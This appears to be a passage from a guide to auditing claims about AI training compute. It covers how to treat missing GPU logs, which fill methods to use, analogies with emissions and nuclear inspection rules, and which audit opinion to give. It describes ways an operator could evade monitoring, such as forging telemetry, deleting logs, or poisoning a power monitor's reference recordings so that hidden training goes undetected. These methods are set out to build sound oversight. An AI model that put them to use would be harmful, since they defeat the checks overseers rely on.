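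The harder decision is whether to require independent sensors. The best argument for requiring them now is that nobody can measure a period after it has ended. Without them, if a dispute arises in 2027 about training in 2026, the operator's own telemetry may be the only record. A site meter that takes two readings a second is also fairly modest equipment, and it reveals much less about a company's models than a re-run does.

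But the evidence is still limited. The current-sensor studies each used one GPU, and the study of site power used simulated data. A client could pay for thousands of false alarms and be no more certain than before. An operator prepared to forge its telemetry could also do its hidden training at an undeclared site, where there would be no sensors. Most clients would do better to spend the same money on searching payment ledgers and checking servers.

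On balance, independent sensors belong in higher-assurance audits, where the auditor assumes the operator may tamper with its equipment. The minimum standard should give the auditor the right to install a fast power meter, and clients who can afford it should try one at a single site. It would make sense to require sensors more widely once someone has tested them on a working cluster of at least a few hundred GPUs, with real customer traffic, and published the false-alarm rate. A regulator that already suspects an operator of training during a promised pause has less reason to wait, because it could use readings from even an unproven meter to decide which hours to investigate first.

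## What to do when logs are missing or incomplete

Most audits run into missing records sooner or later. The example operator's compute balance left 500,000 GPU-hours unexplained, and most of them come from one place. From 8 to 16 June, 2,000 of its GPUs have neither an allocation log nor telemetry:

2,000 GPUs × 9 days × 24 hours = 432,000 GPU-hours

The other 68,000 missing hours come from small gaps scattered over the quarter. The nine missing days could undermine one claim without affecting another. How far the auditor can trust the remaining records depends on why these are missing.

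### Finding the cause

| Cause | Evidence for it | Effect on trust in the remaining logs |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | The collection software was off or not installed, and the backups are empty too | Small, unless the contract required the record |
| Expired on schedule | The deletion setting is older than the audit, and all records of that age are gone | Small, though the operator should have stopped the deletion |
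| Lost in a fault | Repair ticket, error messages, unrelated records lost from the same machine | Small for other machines, but the fault may have damaged surviving entries |
| Withheld | Job counts or deposited hashes prove that the record exists | Serious, because the operator may have selected what it did hand over |
| Altered or deleted | Hashes that don't match, missing sequence numbers, backups that differ | Severe for every record that the same person could edit |

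It often helps to check whether the missing logs come from the same equipment or the same work. A failed log server loses the records of every node that reported to it, whatever those nodes were running. When logs are missing for 2,000 GPUs, a fault is plausible if the GPUs are all in one hall and share a log server, but not if they are spread over three sites and have only a research team in common.

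An operator can disguise deliberate loss of logs as routine expiry or an accident. It could shorten the retention period a week before the audit and call the result routine expiry, so the auditor should check the log of administrator actions for when that setting last changed. The operator could also break a log server on purpose. The auditor can't rule that out from the operator's own ticket, but a supplier's record of the failed disks makes an accident more likely.

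Suppose the example operator says that a log server's storage failed on 8 June and nobody noticed until 17 June. The supplier confirms that it replaced the disks, and the hall's temperature readings, which the operator kept on the same server, are also missing. The auditor can reasonably accept that this was a fault.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), which covers greenhouse gas monitoring, requires a plant to tell its regulator without undue delay if a piece of continuous measuring equipment is out of operation for more than five consecutive days. A compute audit contract should set a much shorter limit for missing logs, perhaps one working day, because other systems may soon overwrite the records that could fill the gap.

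### From a gap to a tested claim

The auditor can treat every gap in the same five steps:

1. Measure the gap in GPU-hours.
2. Look for independent records that cover the same hours.
3. Apply an upper-bound fill to whatever is left, which means treating those hours as if the operator had used them in the way most damaging to the claim.
4. Test each claim separately against the filled total.
5. Report the cause, the size and the treatment of the gap.

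The auditor starts from the inventory when measuring how much is missing, because a damaged log doesn't reliably show how much of it is lost. The auditor should also note which record is missing. If only the telemetry is gone, the allocation log still identifies the job that held each GPU. When a training job held 512 GPUs and 500 have readings near full load, the other 12 were almost certainly working too, since the GPUs in such a job depend on one another. If only the allocation log is gone, the auditor knows how busy the GPUs were but not whose job they ran. The nine days are harder to account for because both records are missing.

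For rented GPUs, the best substitute for a missing log is usually the cloud provider's allocation record, which the operator can't edit. A bill is weaker evidence because it shows hours rented, not work done. Power readings are good evidence that GPUs were idle, but they rarely show what busy GPUs were doing. Network logs can help with that, and so can storage logs, because training jobs write large checkpoints. Experiment trackers can show how long a job ran if the scheduler's record of it is missing.

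A substitute for a missing log is useful only if the same fault or person could not have affected it, so a second copy on the failed server doesn't count. The auditor also has to know that it is accurate. Under US rules on power-plant emissions, a plant needn't fill a gap with estimates if a backup monitor recorded the missing hours and was certified before the gap began (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). A compute auditor can check a substitute by comparing it with the main log in weeks when both exist. If estimates from customer usage records were within 5% of the logged inference hours for the rest of June, the records are decent evidence for the nine missing days, and the auditor can treat 5% of the hours estimated for those days as still unaccounted for.

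How to count hours missing from the logs depends on the operator's claim. They count as full use if the operator claims to have stayed below a limit, and as zero if it promised a minimum amount of safety research.

### Four ways to fill in eight missing tasks

Goyal and colleagues report using 1,929.8 GPU-hours for one set of their experiments on auditor access, which had 1,280 tasks, each on four GPUs. They disclose that this total excludes eight tasks with no surviving accounting record, but they don't explain why the records are missing.

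The other 1,272 tasks took between 2.6 and 229.9 minutes each, with an average of 22.8. Each task also had a time limit of 24 hours. That is enough information to compare several fills:

| Fill for each missing task | GPU-hours added for all eight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the recorded tasks | 12 | 1,942 |
| Median of the largest experiments, 54.1 minutes | 29 | 1,959 |
| Longest recorded task | 123 | 2,052 |
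| Ceiling: four GPUs for 24 hours | 768 | 2,698 |

Using the average for missing records is defensible if their loss was unrelated to task length and the reader only wants a good estimate of the total. This is normally fine for a paper's appendix. But the researchers submitted their tasks in batches of eight, so the missing records might all come from one batch. If that batch belonged to the largest experiments, the average would be too low by more than half, and the median for those experiments, in the second row, would be a better guess.

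An auditor can reasonably assign each missing task the longest recorded run time if other evidence, such as saved results, shows that the missing tasks ran the same code as the rest. This is still an assumption, because a missing task could have run longer than any recorded one. The auditor can instead assign each missing task the scheduler's time limit. This doesn't rely on the recorded tasks, only on proof that the scheduler enforced the limit and that each task ran once. An auditor should use the time limit when the operator might have caused the gap, or when someone will rely on a claim that the total stayed below a figure.

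A claim of "under 2,000 GPU-hours" would pass with only the first two fills, but a claim of "under 3,000" would pass with all four, so the choice of fill would not affect the result. The ceiling is therefore worth trying first.

The gap is also small compared with the further 448.5 GPU-hours that failed, cancelled and superseded attempts used. The researchers report those hours separately, so an auditor who wanted the experiment's total compute use would have to add them before turning to the eight tasks.

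### What other fields do about missing readings

Emissions regulators and nuclear inspectors have dealt with missing data for decades. Their rules are a good starting point, but none fits compute exactly.

US power plants have to measure pollutants such as sulphur dioxide continuously. When a monitor fails, the plant fills the missing hours according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*. The required substitute gets harsher as the share of hours with valid data falls and as the outage gets longer:

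| Hours with valid data | Short outage | Long outage |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | Over 24 hours: 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or that average if higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | Over 8 hours: 95th percentile, or that average if higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
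| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could potentially produce | The same |

A plant with good records can therefore fill a short gap with a realistic figure, while a plant that keeps losing data must use harsher substitute values. In the two harshest tiers, a plant can use a less severe value if it shows that its pollution controls were working properly during the gap. The counterpart in a compute audit would be proof of a physical or software limit, such as a power cap on the GPUs whose logs are missing. Whether a high or low substitute is the safe choice depends on the calculation here too. The rules require low substitutes for oxygen readings, presumably because a low oxygen reading leads to a higher emissions figure.

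An auditor who borrows these tiers must decide which GPUs and what period the percentage covers. The example operator has logs for 98% of its GPU-hours over the quarter, which would put it in the most lenient tier. But it has logs for only 90% of the quarter's hours on the 2,000 affected GPUs, and for 80% of its GPUs during the nine-day gap. Each figure leads to a different fill. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*, plants calculate availability for the monitors at a particular unit or stack. Auditors should likewise calculate it for each group of GPUs that shares a log server, so that good records elsewhere don't raise the percentage for a group with a gap.

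The analogy with emissions rules fails because a power plant's recent readings are a fair guide to its next few hours, while a GPU can switch from customer traffic to training in minutes. An operator could leave its GPUs idle for an hour, turn off the logs for a day, and then leave them idle for another hour. Filling the gap with the average of the hours before and after would record zero use, hiding 240,000 GPU-hours across the example operator's cluster. Emissions rules also deal only with quantity, and a percentile of past activity can't show what the GPUs were used for. The milder tiers are therefore suitable when telemetry is missing for a job the auditor can already identify. If the allocation log is missing too, the auditor should apply the maximum.

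The EU's emissions trading system leaves more to judgement. According to Better Regulation's *Article 66 Treatment of data gaps for emissions reporting*, a plant with missing data must use a suitable method to determine "conservative surrogate data". If it has no written procedure for this, it must write one and submit the change to its monitoring plan for approval. Older European Commission guidance (2016) also quotes a rule that the regulator makes its own conservative estimate in certain cases, such as when the plant has no verified annual report. Both ideas would work well in compute audits. The operator and the auditor should agree in writing on how to estimate missing data before a gap occurs, and the auditor should make the estimate if the operator provides nothing.

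But in emissions trading, a conservative estimate is always one that avoids underestimating emissions, while in a compute audit the conservative estimate may be the higher or the lower one. A commercial auditor also lacks a regulator's powers. A regulator's estimate can determine what a plant owes, but an auditor's estimate has only the consequences that the client wrote into a contract.

Nuclear inspectors calculate "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The U.S. Department of Energy gives the formula:

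MUF = (opening inventory + increases − decreases) − closing inventory

Suppose an operator starts with 10,000 GPUs, receives 300 and returns 200. Its books should list 10,100. If a count finds 10,092, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 8, which is probably one missing server. In nuclear facilities that count separate items, the MUF should be zero, and any other result indicates a problem to investigate. In facilities that process material in bulk, some MUF is normal because measurements are imprecise.

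GPUs and GPU-hours are more like items, which can be counted, while FLOP estimates are more like bulk material, which is measured with some error. An auditor can accept a 5% difference between two FLOP estimates as measurement error, but 432,000 missing GPU-hours need an explanation. The operator also has to measure idle time directly. If it counts all leftover hours as idle, the unexplained remainder will always be zero, even if some use went unrecorded.

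The nuclear analogy fails because inspectors can still check the uranium after a gap in the records. In its safeguards glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains that a problem with a seal or camera doesn't necessarily mean that someone removed material, and that inspectors ultimately settle the matter by verifying the material itself. A compute auditor has no equivalent check, because finding all 2,000 GPUs in their racks on 17 June doesn't show what ran on them the week before.

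### Testing the claims against the nine days

Despite the gap, the example operator's claim that it did no training run above 10^25 FLOP holds if the unexplained hours used 16-bit format. Adding all 500,000 of those hours, including the nine days, to its largest declared run would bring the total to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP at the full 16-bit peak. In 8-bit format the total could reach 1.16 × 10^25, so the auditor needs evidence of the number format in use around the gap, such as telemetry from the days on either side. Even in 16-bit format, the total could exceed 10^25 if the figure for the declared run were 3% too low.

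Now suppose the operator also claims that it paused all training from 8 to 16 June. The auditor cannot support this claim, even though the logs for the other 8,000 GPUs contain no training jobs, because a single job on the remaining 2,000 would make it false. At 50% of the 16-bit peak, those 2,000 GPUs could have done 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP in that period, about a tenth of the operator's largest run.

An average wouldn't be evidence of what the 2,000 GPUs did. Training took up 9.0 million of the quarter's 21.6 million GPU-hours, so using the quarterly average would assign 180,000 of the missing hours to training. Using the average for the other 8,000 GPUs during the pause would assign none.

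The substitutes might help a little. If each GPU draws 100 watts when idle and 600 when training, the hall would use 1 megawatt less with all 2,000 idle than with all of them training. A meter reading near the idle level for nine days would be good evidence that most of them were idle, though 40 GPUs at full load would add only 20 kilowatts and might go unnoticed. But the operator says the GPUs were serving customers, so a high reading would fit both its account and a secret training run.

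The operator might offer a checkpoint from 17 June with the same hash as one it deposited on 7 June. That would prove it still had an unchanged copy of the model, but it could have trained a second copy. The operator would do better to narrow the claim to the 8,000 GPUs with logs. The auditor could support the narrower claim, as long as the limit appears in the claim itself and not in a footnote.

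A claim about a share of compute can still pass with the same gap in the logs. Suppose the operator reports 4.32 million GPU-hours of safety research, exactly 20% of the total, and 150,000 of them fall in the nine days. If those hours are not counted as safety research, the share drops to 19.3%, still above the agreed minimum of 19%. If all 432,000 missing hours had been reported as safety research, the share would drop to 18% and the claim would fail.

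### Gaps that raise alarms, and corrupt records that don't

The nine days were easy to find because the compute balance didn't add up. A false record can be more dangerous than a missing one because the balance may still add up.

Kimpson distinguishes loud failures from silent ones. In the current-sensor study, one part of the reference recordings of declared work trained the system to recognize such work, and the other part set the alarm threshold.

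When Kimpson left idle time out of both parts, the system raised an alarm during 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. That made it useless as a monitor, but the failure was obvious.

In the silent case, idle time was missing from the first part and present in the second. The system treated the idle recordings as unusual, which raised the alarm threshold so far that hidden training no longer triggered it. The system missed all 188 hidden training periods that the complete version had detected, and it raised no alarms on declared work either. An inspector would have seen no alarms and assumed that all was well.

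An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by running a small amount of training while the inspector makes the reference recordings. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the threshold, the system stopped detecting the best-hidden training run, in which training and inference shared the GPU.

Kimpson's remedy is a positive control, which tests whether the monitor raises an alarm during known training. In the first silent case, the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of openly run training, so one test would have exposed it. But after the deliberate corruption, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of open training while missing the hidden kind. The control therefore has to use training that resembles the kind the inspector is worried about. Kimpson also recommends that the inspector witness the reference recordings and spread them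 over several sessions.

The distinction applies to ordinary logs too. An auditor can easily see that an allocation log is missing, but may not notice a false entry. If the operator had falsely recorded the 2,000 GPUs as out of service for nine days, the balance would have shown 68,000 unexplained hours instead of 500,000, and the operator would have looked better than it does with an honest gap. The past data an auditor uses to fill a gap can also be corrupt without the auditor noticing. If someone had lowered the recorded activity in May, an estimate for June based on May's highest reading would be too low.

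An auditor can easily run a positive control on a compute log by having someone start a job on a few GPUs that the operator has marked as broken, then checking whether any record shows it. A large job that goes through the scheduler is a poor control because it will appear in the log even if smaller jobs that bypass the scheduler don't.

### Choosing the audit opinion

Financial auditors have four standard opinions, which also work for compute claims. An unqualified opinion means the claim is correct in all important respects. A qualified opinion means it is correct except for a stated matter that is limited enough that it doesn't make the rest unreliable. An adverse opinion means the claim is wrong. A disclaimer means the auditor gives no opinion because there wasn't enough evidence.

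| Situation | Opinion |
|---|---|
| The claim holds even with the upper-bound fill | Unqualified, with the gap disclosed |
| The gap exceeds the tolerance, but it is confined to known GPUs and dates and the claim holds for the rest | Qualified |
| The missing hours could decide whether the claim is true | Disclaimer |
| Evidence shows that the claim is false by more than the tolerance | Adverse |
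| The operator refused access to records that could not have changed the result | Qualified at best, with the refusal listed |
| The operator refused access to records that could have changed the result, or deleted them after a request | Disclaimer, and the auditor should consider resigning |

Missing logs alone never justify an adverse opinion, which requires evidence that the claim is false. If a recovered backup showed 300 of the GPUs training a model on 10 June, the opinion on the pause would change from a disclaimer to adverse.

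Refusing to provide records deserves harsher treatment than losing the same amount to a technical fault. An operator that refuses a request has usually read the records first, so it may be withholding them because of what they contain, while a disk failure doesn't depend on their contents. A refusal therefore gives the auditor less reason to believe that the other records are complete.

One gap can lead to different opinions on different claims:

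| The example operator's claim | Result with the upper-bound fill | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10^25 FLOP | At most 9.8 × 10^24, in 16-bit format | Unqualified |
| At least 20% of available hours went to safety research | 19.3%, within the tolerance | Unqualified |
| Declared uses account for all compute to within 0.5% | 2.3% unexplained, but 0.3% outside the gap | Qualified |
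| No training from 8 to 16 June | Could be false on 2,000 GPUs | Disclaimer |

A qualified opinion suits the third claim because the exception covers 2% of the hours and the rest is sound. It would be misleading for the fourth, where the exception covers a fifth of the GPUs for the entire promised pause. Many readers would see "paused training, with one exception" and remember only that training was paused.

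The report should describe the gap in the same place as the opinion. For the threshold claim, the note might read:

> Logs for 2,000 GPUs are missing from 8 to 16 June (432,000 GPU-hours, 2.0% of the total). The operator attributes this to a failed log server, and the supplier's repair record supports this. The auditor found no independent record of the work done. For this claim, the auditor counted these hours, and another 68,000 with no explanation, as part of the largest training run, and assumed the GPUs ran in 16-bit format at peak speed.

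A reader who doubts the treatment can then redo the calculation.

### Whether to presume a breach

Some clients will want a simpler rule that treats missing logs as proof of cheating. Baker and colleagues point out that when a party refuses to cooperate, an inspector could presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or could treat the refusal itself as a violation of procedure. Without such a rule, an operator that has broken its promise can delete the evidence and accept a disclaimer, which is less embarrassing than an adverse opinion.

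Honest companies lose logs too, so presuming that an operator with missing logs cheated would be wrong most of the time unless cheating were common or accidents rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a regulator audits 100 operators. Two are cheating and delete the logs that would expose them, and 10% of the honest ones accidentally lose several days of logs. About 12 operators then have gaps, and about ten of those are honest.

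It is better to treat poor record-keeping and a breach of the claim as separate offences. The contract can set a modest fixed penalty for poor record-keeping, whatever the cause, and raise it with each repeat. The auditor should presume a breach of the claim only when the operator had a choice, such as when it refuses to produce a record that exists or deletes one after the auditor has asked for it. The client also has to decide in advance what consequences the operator will face if the auditor disclaims an opinion. If a lender releases the next part of a loan whether or not the auditor could reach an opinion, an operator that is cheating still does best by deleting the logs.

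Between accepting a gap and declaring a breach, there are several intermediate responses. Baker and colleagues list five for ambiguous findings, in roughly increasing order of severity. They wrote them for agreements between states, but most have a commercial version:

| Response | In an agreement between states | For the nine-day gap |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Questions, perhaps through a permanent joint commission | Ask for the repair ticket and the supplier's confirmation |
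| Focused investigation | More sampling and analysis of the suspicious site or activity | Interview the staff on duty and examine every checkpoint saved that week |
| More intrusive verification | More detailed test results, or direct inspection of code | Open the run records of each project with access to the 2,000 GPUs |
| Precautionary pause | Some or all clusters go offline during the investigation | Rarely justified, because the nine days are over |
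| Partial penalty or threat | Part of the penalty, or a chance of the full one | Withhold part of a payment that depends on the claim |

A focused investigation takes time and money from both sides, so the prospect of one gives the operator a reason to keep better logs. The partial penalty is for an operator that commits a series of small violations, each too ambiguous to punish in full. A commercial auditor can carry out the first three responses if the contract allows them, but only the client or a regulator can impose the last two.

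For the nine-day gap, the auditor should probably stop after the focused investigation if the supplier confirms the fault and the interviews are consistent. If a second log server fails during the next promised pause, the auditor has good reason to start with the more intrusive checks.
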